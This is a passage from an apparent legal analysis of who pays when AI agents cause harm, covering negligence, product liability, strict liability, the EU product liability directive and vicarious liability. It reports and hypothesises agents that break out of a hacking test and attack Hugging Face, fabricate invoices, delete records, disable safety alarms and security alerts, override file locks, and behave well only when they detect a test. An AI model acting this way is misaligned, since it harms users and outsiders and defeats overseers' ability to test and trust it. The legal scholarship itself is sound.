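Published research and legislation can put a developer on notice, as its own tests can. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical computer worm that a model wrote during a capability test and that escaped from the test environment. They also described a hypothetical model that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. A plaintiff suing over the intrusions of July 2026 could show the jury that legal scholars had published similar scenarios two years earlier. California law also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model acting without meaningful human oversight does something that would be extortion or theft if a person did it. The statute covers only very large harms, but it makes it difficult for a developer to claim that nobody had thought of such behaviour.

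Internal warnings, such as the one OpenAI's staff received in June before the attack on Hugging Face, are even better evidence of foreseeability. Since the summer's disclosures, every developer that runs hacking tests has known that models may attack outsiders, so foreseeability will be easier for future victims to prove than for the first ones.

If no test, paper or incident has revealed the behaviour, the plaintiff has to argue that the developer should have known about it. Rane supports this approach in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, arguing that because people cannot predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, what is foreseeable depends largely on how diligently a system's creators investigate it. A developer could not then plead ignorance of behaviour that a reasonable investigation would have revealed. The plaintiff would still need an expert to say what such an investigation would have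 found, and it might have found nothing if the model behaves well whenever it detects signs that it is being tested.

### Abungu's case for relaxing the duty stage

Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they created. Engineers make what Abungu calls abstraction choices when they decide which features of a problem to specify and which to leave out. Developers use very large neural networks because these perform better than simpler models that people can understand, and in reinforcement learning they leave the model to find its own way to a reward. Because developers give up some understanding and control in exchange for performance, Abungu concludes that courts should make it easier for injured people to sue them.

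The proposed change applies to duty, and its effect would depend on the state:

- In states such as Oregon, courts effectively presume foreseeability at this stage, so Abungu would change nothing.
- Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also start from a presumption of duty but let policy reasons defeat it. Abungu would confine those reasons to extraordinary circumstances, such as national security.
- New York's courts examine the particular facts. Abungu would have them accept a general category instead: any personal injury that results from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the defendant's autonomous agent.

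Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that assigns too low a priority to a heart patient, who dies. Under New York's approach, the developer could argue that the error came from an unpredictable interaction between the agent and the hospital's data, and a judge might dismiss the case. Under the proposal, the court would go on to consider breach and proximate cause.

The premise about design choices is open to challenge. Abungu considers the objection that opacity is intrinsic to these systems, and replies that different choices could reduce it significantly. But the alternatives include decision trees and rule-based systems, which nobody can use to build a general-purpose agent. The real choice for such a product is whether to make it at all. That sounds more like an argument for liability without proof of carelessness than one about negligence. Abungu's argument is stronger for the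 choices developers make after training, such as how much freedom to give an agent and how closely to monitor it.

Another objection, from the tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, is that liability for unforeseeable harm can't make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they can't anticipate. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter later in the case, that compensating victims is a goal in itself, and that the change might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

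The reform would change little, because the developer could still make the first of these replies, that the chain of events was unexpected, to the jury under proximate cause. Judges could still end some cases early by ruling that no reasonable jury could find breach or causation. Even so, getting past the duty stage helps plaintiffs. Kentucky's courts stopped deciding foreseeability as part of duty largely because judges had been dismissing too many claims before trial.

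Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury claims against developers of highly autonomous agents, which carry out many steps towards a human's goal or write and run their own code. None of the intrusions and data losses of 2025 and 2026 is known to have physically injured anyone, so the proposal would not have helped Hugging Face or PocketOS.

### When the only loss is money

Companies harmed by AI agents face another obstacle, which has little to do with foreseeability. Courts readily compensate bodily injury, property damage and the income lost as a result, but they usually refuse to compensate pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any such injury or damage. Choi gives the usual reasons: these losses are diffuse and hard to measure, they could expose a defendant to almost unlimited claims, and contracts allocate them better.

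The rule dates back at least to *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), in which a dry dock damaged a steamboat's propeller and the people who had hired the boat could not recover for the time they lost. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money by relying on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared for a client, but could not recover from the accountants in negligence.

Ramakrishnan applies the rule to an agent whose user tells it to keep an online business profitable, and which defrauds a stranger to do so. Even if the developer was careless and the fraud was foreseeable, the victim has no negligence claim against the developer, because the loss is purely financial and the victim and developer had no prior relationship. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". Similar gaps exist for emotional distress, so customers harassed by an agent trying to stop them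 cancelling might also have no remedy.

A contract, another special relationship, or a defendant's invitation to rely on what it says can still create a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. Choi adds professional malpractice and some data-breach cases to these exceptions, and notes that a minority of courts allow recovery if they can limit it in an identifiable way. Being a customer helped Jake Moffatt recover a purely financial loss from Air Canada, under Canadian law, after he relied on the airline's chatbot.

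In the bookkeeping case, the wholesaler can sue the software company under their contract, but it has no contract with the model's developer. A court would probably treat the $400,000 in uncollected bills as pure economic loss, unless the wholesaler persuaded the court that the deleted records were damaged property.

The victims of the 2026 intrusions would have similar trouble. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law currently offers no remedy for this. Hugging Face has a somewhat better case, since the agents ran code on its machines and it had to rebuild them. The organisations that noticed nothing until Anthropic told them may have no loss to show beyond the cost of checking their systems. In cases like these, the economic-loss rule may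 well protect developers more than any argument about foreseeability.

### Ramakrishnan's wider duty and malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would nevertheless keep negligence as the main basis of AI liability. Negligence can cover a model that escapes while its developer is still using it internally, which product liability may not. It also lets courts consider a model's benefits to people who never paid for it. Ramakrishnan proposes two additions, neither of which is established law yet.

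One is a wider duty on developers to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort, such as fraud, if a person did it. The duty would cover purely financial losses, so the defrauded stranger could sue. Ramakrishnan offers several justifications: developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, the public would expect it of them, victims depend on their care, and they made the agent that committed the wrong. A general duty to prevent financial loss through fraud would be too broad, since a programming teacher might be sued whenever a former pupil committed a crime online.

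Ramakrishnan's wider duty would help with only some hidden behaviour. An employee who deletes the wrong file has made a mistake, and the law would treat an agent's similar mistake no more severely. The bookkeeping agent's fabricated invoices fit the duty better, because a person who knowingly produced them might be committing fraud. But fraud depends on a state of mind, and the developer would say that its model had merely filled a gap with plausible text. A court might never need to distinguish misaligned behaviour from plain error under current law, but it often would under the wider duty, and both sides would then need experts to interpret the model's reasoning and internal activity.

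The other addition is a behavioural malfunction rule for proving breach. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, that alone would entitle the plaintiff to have a jury decide whether the developer was careless. The jury could find for the plaintiff without further evidence of what the developer did wrong, though it would not have to. Courts already allow a similar inference, called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), when an accident is of a type that ordinarily results from negligence.

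Such a rule would change the value of claims. A plaintiff who has a 60% chance of winning $400,000, and must spend $150,000 on experts and lawyers, gains $90,000 on average by suing. If the rule removed $100,000 of expert costs and left the odds unchanged, the average gain would rise to $190,000, and the plaintiff could insist on a larger settlement. Suitable experts may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and still depend on them for access to models.

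If plaintiffs don't need to prove carelessness, they may do less to uncover it, and the public may learn less about how developers work. Ramakrishnan answers that evidence of bad conduct still increases damages. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI over suicides have already alleged that it rushed safety testing, although they could have relied more heavily on the chatbot's messages.

Hidden behaviour is a more serious problem. The rule treats an egregious malfunction as strong evidence of carelessness, because the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. This inference is plausible for a chatbot that openly encourages suicide, but much less so for a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, since a careful developer might have tested it at length and found nothing.

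The rule can still be defended in such cases because the developer has the test records and the plaintiff does not. A developer that tested thoroughly can produce its records and ask the jury to reject the inference. Ramakrishnan also considers a stronger version, in which the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. A jury that could not tell whether the testing had been adequate would then have to decide that question in the plaintiff's favour.

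## Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, a jury would not have to decide whether a developer had tested its model enough, because the developer would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

In the earlier negligence example, a developer that skipped a $3 million round of testing with a 40% chance of finding the flaw was careless but escaped liability. Under strict liability, the developer would pay whenever the flaw did damage, so it would have good reason to buy a test that saves $3.2 million on average. If the chance of finding the flaw were only 20%, the developer would skip the test even under strict liability, but it would pay for any damage.

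Some victims of AI systems can rely on US product liability or the European Union's new product liability directive. A few scholars would add the US rule on abnormally dangerous activities. All three have large gaps, especially for businesses.

### How a plaintiff proves a defect

American product liability covers defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular item, such as one car with a badly fitted brake. Such defects will rarely matter for AI, because every customer of a model uses the same model. Ramakrishnan thinks a model's bad behaviour fits better as a design defect.

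Courts have two tests for a defective design, and states differ over which to use. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, usually in comparison with a safer design that the maker could have used. Under California's standard jury instruction on risk and utility, once the plaintiff has shown that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design would have cost.

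A plaintiff with a hidden-behaviour claim should prefer the consumer-expectations test, because the developer's knowledge is irrelevant to it. No buyer of a bookkeeping agent expects it to delete invoices and invent new ones, however well it behaved in testing. The risk-utility test is harder to meet if nobody knows how to train the behaviour out of the model, because there may be no safer model to compare it with. The plaintiff can get round this by arguing that the design is the whole product, including the permissions and backups around the model. An agent whose deletions can be undone is then a feasible alternative, even if nobody can build one that never deletes the wrong file.

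Claims for failure to warn are weaker. The California Supreme Court held in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning* (1991), an asbestos case, that a manufacturer must warn only of risks that were known or knowable with the science of the time. A developer that has seen its agent delete records can warn customers about that risk. Otherwise it can only warn in general terms that the agent may misbehave, which tells customers very little.

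A plaintiff who cannot identify the defect can sometimes use the malfunction rule. If an accident is the kind that usually results from a defect, such as a new car's brakes failing on the drive home, and the plaintiff can rule out other likely causes, the jury may infer that the product was defective. Ramakrishnan modeled the proposed addition to negligence law on this rule. It would spare the owner of the deleted invoices from having to explain why the agent fabricated new ones, although the developer might well blame how the deployer set up the agent.

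These rules are less strict than their name suggests. Ramakrishnan points out that risk-utility and warning claims come close to negligence, and that courts using the consumer-expectations test could very often have reached the same result by inferring carelessness from the accident. The remaining difference from negligence matters when a model has passed its tests. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT alleges that the company rushed its safety testing. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the family's other claim, that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replied in November 2025 that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the model had passed. If true, this is a good answer to the allegation of carelessness but a poor answer to the claim about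 customer expectations.

### Whether a model is a product

Product liability applies to products and not to services, and American law has not settled which of these an AI model is.

The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters, over her son's suicide. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her product liability claims, arguing that its chatbot was a service. The judge refused in May 2025. Moody's *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* explains that the mother had complained of specific features, such as the lack of age checks and the lack of a way to report problems. *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, quotes the central passage of the ruling, which treats the app as a product where the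 claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Morrison Foerster and Ramakrishnan both say the judge ruled that the chatbot is a product, but Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats the question as still open. The disagreement has little practical effect, because the judge was deciding only whether the case could continue on the facts the mother alleged, and the parties settled before anyone tested those facts. A trial court's ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

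The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the harm usually comes from its words. It should be easier with an agent. Deleting a database or breaking into a server expresses no idea, so the exception in *Garcia* would rarely help the developer of an agent that did either.

Courts have disagreed about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product. In the litigation over teenagers' use of social media, a federal judge in California accepted in 2023 that some design features could be products. A California state judge decided the same year that the platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims to proceed. In June 2026 a California court upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI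 Tort Litigation* quotes the judge's finding of substantial evidence that design features caused harm, regardless of the content on the platform. Meta expects to win on appeal. The verdict encourages plaintiffs who challenge a chatbot's design, but it doesn't establish that software is a product, because a company can also be negligent in designing a service.

OpenAI is arguing in at least two courts that ChatGPT is not a product. In February 2026, San Francisco's Superior Court coordinated twelve cases in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or encouraged suicide. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in those cases. If the court agreed, the product claims would fail, but the plaintiffs could continue in negligence. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits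 over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company again denied that ChatGPT can be a product.

A plaintiff who wins this argument may still lose if the injury was not physical. According to Mondaq, a federal court in New York dismissed claims over gambling addiction in *De Leon v. DraftKings* because the state's product liability law requires physical injury. If a chatbot drove someone into a delusion, that person might have no product liability claim in New York.

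Congress could settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

### A model that nobody bought

Product liability requires a sale or some other commercial distribution, so it does not cover the most serious misaligned behaviour on record, in which agents broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test. OpenAI sells one of the two models involved, but no customer had bought the agents that did the damage.

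Ramakrishnan gives further examples, all of which negligence covers. A thief might steal a dangerous model that its developer had stored carelessly, or a spy at an outside testing company might misuse a copy that the developer had lent the company. In another hypothetical, a developer uses an unreleased model to promote its chatbots on message boards, where the model encourages a man's delusions about his brother until the man attacks him. The brother has no product liability claim because the developer never distributed the model.

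Courts could broaden the meaning of distribution to include giving a model away for no commercial reason. But every company in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects, so a hobbyist who built a free app on the model might then owe as much as the model's developer.

A similar difficulty arises when a developer uses a private model to monitor its public models for misuse and the private model misses an attack. The victim has a product claim if the monitor is part of the public product, but only a negligence claim if it is a separate internal tool. Liability would then depend on how engineers had connected the two systems, which is unrelated to how careful they were.

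Strangers can also do badly under a test based on what consumers expect. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of a fertiliser bomb sued the fertiliser's manufacturer. The court dismissed the product claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A product claim by a company whose servers an agent attacked could fail for a similar reason if the agent had served its own user well. A weak product claim may even damage a good negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury that found no defect in a car's design could not also find that General Motors had designed it negligently.

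The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, relies on public nuisance and the state's unfair competition law instead. That choice is only weak evidence about private claims, because the state is seeking penalties and a change in OpenAI's conduct, whereas product liability compensates injured people.

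### Blasting, tigers and frontier models

American courts also impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, and this rule does not require a sale. The usual example is blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris onto a neighbour's land however careful the crew is. Under the *Third Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity qualifies if it meets two conditions:

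- It creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- It is not in common usage.

Under the older *Second Restatement*, common usage is only one of six factors a court weighs. Physical harm means injury to people or damage to property, so the rule does not cover an agent that causes only financial loss.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil would apply strict liability to frontier AI, as with blasting or keeping a pet tiger. Weil argues mainly that when a behaviour emerges that science can neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and negligence law does not cover the decision to develop the model. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favours strict liability, because AI's creators admit they do not know what their technology can do.

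Ramakrishnan replies that courts do find it careless to go ahead with an activity at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that dangerous misaligned behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine*.

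Weil also worries that victims will be unable to prove that a missing test caused their injury. Ramakrishnan responds by citing *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a federal appeals court held that a jury may find that carelessness caused an accident if the carelessness made that kind of accident more likely.

Ramakrishnan is probably right about a model with a known tendency to encourage suicide. But Weil has the better argument about a general-purpose model whose developer tested it well and found nothing serious. To hold that developer negligent, a jury would have to decide that a flaw nobody had seen was reason enough not to release a model useful to millions of people. *Lance* does not go nearly that far. The disagreement is therefore about whether the victim or the developer should bear the cost of the harm when the developer was careful.

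Legislatures can impose strict liability without waiting for the courts. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill published in July, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon developed with an AI model's help. The known incidents involving AI agents in 2025 and 2026 were presumably too small to qualify.

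### Benefits to others, and misuse

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does while earning only part of the benefit. Suppose a diagnostic feature earns its developer $10 million a year and is worth $100 million a year to patients beyond what they pay for it, but its reasonable but wrong diagnoses do $20 million of harm a year. Under strict liability the developer would lose $10 million a year, so it withdraws the feature, and society loses a net benefit of $90 million a year. Under negligence a careful developer keeps the feature, and the injured patients bear the $20 million in harm.

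Weil would address this by subsidizing AI development that benefits the public. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer could take a general grant, withdraw the feature anyway and still be $10 million better off. The subsidy would have to depend on the developer keeping the feature, and governments would struggle to set the right amount for every useful thing a general-purpose model can do. The same problem affects individual answers. If a developer had to pay whenever somebody used information about a medicine's safe dose to harm themselves, it would train the model to refuse many ordinary questions.

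A general rule of liability without proof of carelessness looks even worse in cases of misuse. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for the theft.

A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would adopt it. Courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger lies in what the buyer does. These capabilities may also come into common usage as more developers build equally capable models. Dangerous capabilities are also hard to define. The ability to attack a power grid without human help presumably counts, but the ability to find flaws in complicated software is harder to classify.

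Some of these objections do not apply to misaligned behaviour. When an agent attacks strangers against its operator's wishes, no wrongdoer stands between the developer and the victim, and the danger comes from the activity itself. Testing a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off seems closer to blasting than selling a chatbot does. Few companies run such tests, and each can choose when and where. A court might therefore accept strict liability for these tests well before it did so for released products. The victim would still have to show physical harm, which is difficult if the agents only copied files.

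AI liability may need more than one rule. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses of AI or different kinds of harm.

### What the EU directive changes

European legislators have settled several questions that American courts are still debating. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive. According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new law covers damage to people, as opposed to companies, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A model that went on sale in the EU in November 2026 probably stays under the 1985 rules until its developer substantially modifies it.

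The directive defines software as a product, and its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles) mention AI systems. It covers software whether it runs in the cloud or on the customer's machine, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would not work. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The recitals add that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so a developer will find it hard to argue that the law does not cover surprising behaviour.

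Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. This is a considerable change in many European countries, though American litigants already have broad access to their opponents' documents. An injured consumer could ask for the agent's logs and the developer's test reports, including any sign that the model had recognised it was being tested.

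The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement that exists to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

If there is a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes a defect, or the causal link, once the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

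An agent that wipes a family's photographs has obviously malfunctioned, and its developer will need a good explanation. The presumption for complicated cases will matter more when the misbehaviour is gradual, as when a health assistant plays down a user's symptoms for months.

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property that people use only for work. It also excludes any data that people use for work, even if they also use it privately. If an agent ruins a freelance photographer's laptop, which she also uses privately, she can claim for the laptop but not for her clients' pictures. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own.

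Developers also lose a possible limit on their exposure. The 1985 directive let a state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at €70 million or more. The new directive drops this option, which matters because one flaw in a model with millions of users could injure many of them.

### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This means the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew. A developer therefore cannot use its own ignorance as a defence if published research offered a way to find the defect.

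Liability is less clear for a developer that knew its model could recognise tests. The developer would argue that knowing that a test is unreliable is different from knowing what it missed.

Courts considered a similar argument about infected blood. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions sued in the English High Court, which was then applying EU rules. The judge rejected the defence because the suppliers knew that some blood carried the virus, even though for part of the period no test could show which bags were infected. In 1999, an Amsterdam court had accepted the defence over HIV-infected blood that had passed the tests available at the time.

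If courts follow the English approach, the defence will probably fail for fabricated records, unauthorised deletions and attacks on outsiders, because developers have already published examples of all three. It might still succeed for a kind of behaviour that nobody had described. The Dutch approach is more favourable to developers, but they would have to prove that no accessible method could have exposed the flaw. A developer would have a weak case if it had neither examined the model's internal activity nor told the model about the test to see whether its behaviour changed, since researchers can already do both, and peralice did the latter with Fable 5.2.

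The defence also becomes harder to use over time. If a product remains under the manufacturer's control, as software does while its developer keeps updating it, knowledge that becomes available after release can also count. Once customers' logs contain a clear example of the behaviour, the developer can hardly argue that the defect is undiscoverable, and it risks paying for every later injury if it leaves the model running.

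If a developer knew in late 2026 that its tests could be gamed, the defence probably would not protect it from liability for familiar kinds of misbehaviour. But no court has yet applied the new text, and the disagreement over blood shows that national courts may reach different answers.

Member states can also remove the defence. Under the 1985 directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products and Spain for food and medicines. A state may keep an existing rule of this kind if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. It may introduce a new one only for specific categories of product, and the rule must be proportionate and serve the public interest. If a state did this for AI agents, their developers would be liable there even for defects that no scientist could have found.

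Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. If a state misses the deadline, an injured consumer normally cannot sue a private company under the directive alone, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Developers may therefore face different rules in different countries for some time.

The Commission had also planned to help people who sue over a defendant's fault. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Both companies and consumers could have used these rules. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so later that year.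 Companies harmed by AI agents in Europe must now rely on each country's ordinary fault rules.

### One agent, two accidents

Suppose a company sells an agent that manages connected devices in homes and offices. In one home, a carbon monoxide alarm keeps interrupting the agent's work, so the agent switches it off. The boiler then leaks carbon monoxide, and the customer needs $80,000 of hospital treatment. A month later, at an accounting firm, the same agent overwrites the control software of four servers to get past a lock on some files. The firm spends $40,000 on new servers and $110,000 on rebuilding its data, and loses $250,000 of business. Neither behaviour had appeared in testing.

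| Regime | Consumer's $80,000 | Firm's $400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| US product liability | Probably recoverable if the agent is a product | $40,000 probably recoverable; the rest uncertain |
| Abnormally dangerous activities | Probably not recoverable | Probably not recoverable |
| EU directive | Probably recoverable | Not recoverable |

In the United States, the consumer has a physical injury and can argue that nobody expects a household agent to disable a safety alarm. The clean test record does not defeat that claim. The firm can argue that the ruined servers are damaged property, separate from the agent it bought. Its claim for the data is more doubtful, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property, and the economic-loss rule may block its claim for lost business.

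Neither victim is likely to persuade a court that selling an office and household agent is abnormally dangerous, because the activity is too ordinary and most of the agent's mistakes injure nobody. If the agent had instead attacked the firm's servers during a test at the developer, there would be no product claim, but the comparison with blasting would be more plausible.

Under the EU directive, the consumer can argue that the disabled alarm was an obvious malfunction. The developer would then have to rebut the presumption of a defect or prove the development-risk defence. That defence looks weak, since OpenAI has already published a case in which an agent disabled security alerts. The firm has no claim under the directive, because it is not a natural person and used its servers only for work, so it would have to prove fault under national law. Its prospects would depend heavily on the country,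 since French courts can compensate purely financial loss under their general fault rule, whereas German courts usually do not.

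## How the loss is divided between developer, deployer and user

When an AI agent causes damage, liability law determines which of its developer, deployer and user owe the victim money. The contracts between them then determine who ultimately bears the cost, and the standard contracts favour the developer.

### Employees, chatbots and vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay if its delivery driver carelessly hits a cyclist while working, even if it chose and supervised the driver with care. The usual justifications are that the employer controls the work and profits from it, and that the driver probably could not pay. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employer does not pay for harm from an independent course of conduct that the employee never meant to serve the employer's purposes. Companies also do not usually pay for the mistakes of independent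 contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the work.

An AI agent resembles an employee, but it is not a legal agent because the law does not recognise it as a person. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that agency requires both sides to agree, and current models cannot really give agreement. An employer cannot be held liable for an employee's wrong if no employee committed one. A company may still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing an agent (negligent selection) or monitoring it (negligent supervision). If the behaviour was hidden, the deployer can answer both claims by pointing to the agent's clean test record.

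The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* avoided the problem. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. He wrote that the chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The airline was therefore liable for its own carelessness. Mondaq's *Airline ordered to compensate a BC man* explains that the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate.

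This reasoning suggests that the deployer is liable, because the customer deals with the deployer's website regardless of who built the model. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, but few judges are likely to accept that a company's software is a separate party from the company.

### *Mobley*: the vendor as agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the agent is the software company, not its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. The companies all turned him down, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

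American employment discrimination law covers an employer and "any agent" of that employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let part of a case against Workday proceed (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). Employers had allegedly delegated some of their hiring decisions to Workday, whose software recommended some candidates and rejected others. The judge contrasted Workday with the seller of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out every applicant over forty. That seller makes no hiring decisions, so it is not the employer's agent.

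Workday can object that agency requires control, and that its customers do not control how its algorithm works. Chang answers that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can overrule a rejection, change the settings or cancel the contract. On this view, whether the vendor is an agent depends on how much weight its output carries, so it is an agent if recruiters could reject the software's recommendations but almost never do. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is not an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

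Chang also uses the test to explain why a user sometimes remains responsible. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over a false answer that ChatGPT gave a journalist, who recognised the error within about an hour and a half. The journalist had chosen the question and judged the answer, so under the test OpenAI had not taken over any decision.

*Mobley* is still some way from a verdict, and no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants across the country to sue together, in a case that covers about 1.1 billion applications. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report her view that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under that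 law, so the claims do not depend on whether Workday's customers are also liable. In July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). Workday denies that its software discriminated. It says that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that it tests them rigorously, according to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*.

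Good test results would not be a complete defense. The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent, so bias that testing missed can still create liability. But the theory in *Mobley* depends on statutes that mention agents. Ordinary negligence law has no equivalent, so the case would be little help to a company whose database an AI agent had deleted.

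### Objections to treating models like employees

Some scholars would make developers and users pay whenever a model does something that would be a tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan objects that this would leave large gaps. For example, a user might send an agent to buy party supplies, and along the way it might defraud a stranger in an unrelated conversation. If the agent were an employee, the fraud would fall outside the scope of its employment. The same limit would rule out liability for some of the most worrying misaligned behaviour, where an agent pursues a goal of its own instead of working for its operator. Liability would arguably remain if the agent broke into a server to finish its task, since it would still be working for its operator.

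The rule would also direct courts to examine the model's conduct when they should be examining the developer's. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. A court might call the model negligent if it made up the answer. But if the model took the answer from a faulty database that the developer had supplied, only the developer acted unreasonably. Developers might respond to the rule by choosing the wrong precautions. Training a model to refuse suspicious requests would make it look careful, while checking customers' identities would not, even though it might prevent more harm.

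It is also unclear what standard of care a model should meet. A court could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of human doctors, but this test fails once nearly all doctors rely on the same model, because their error rate is then the model's own and the model always meets the standard. If a general-purpose assistant burns down a house while managing its appliances, there is no obvious human job to compare it with.

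Ramakrishnan concedes that vicarious liability has one advantage, which is that it could get around the economic-loss rule, because fraud is an intentional tort and its victims can recover financial losses. Ramakrishnan sees no great conceptual difficulty in saying that a model intended to deceive, provided it can pursue ends in service of a goal. This makes vicarious liability more workable for wrongs that look deliberate than for accidents, though Ramakrishnan still prefers the wider duty of care.

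### Working out which AI did it

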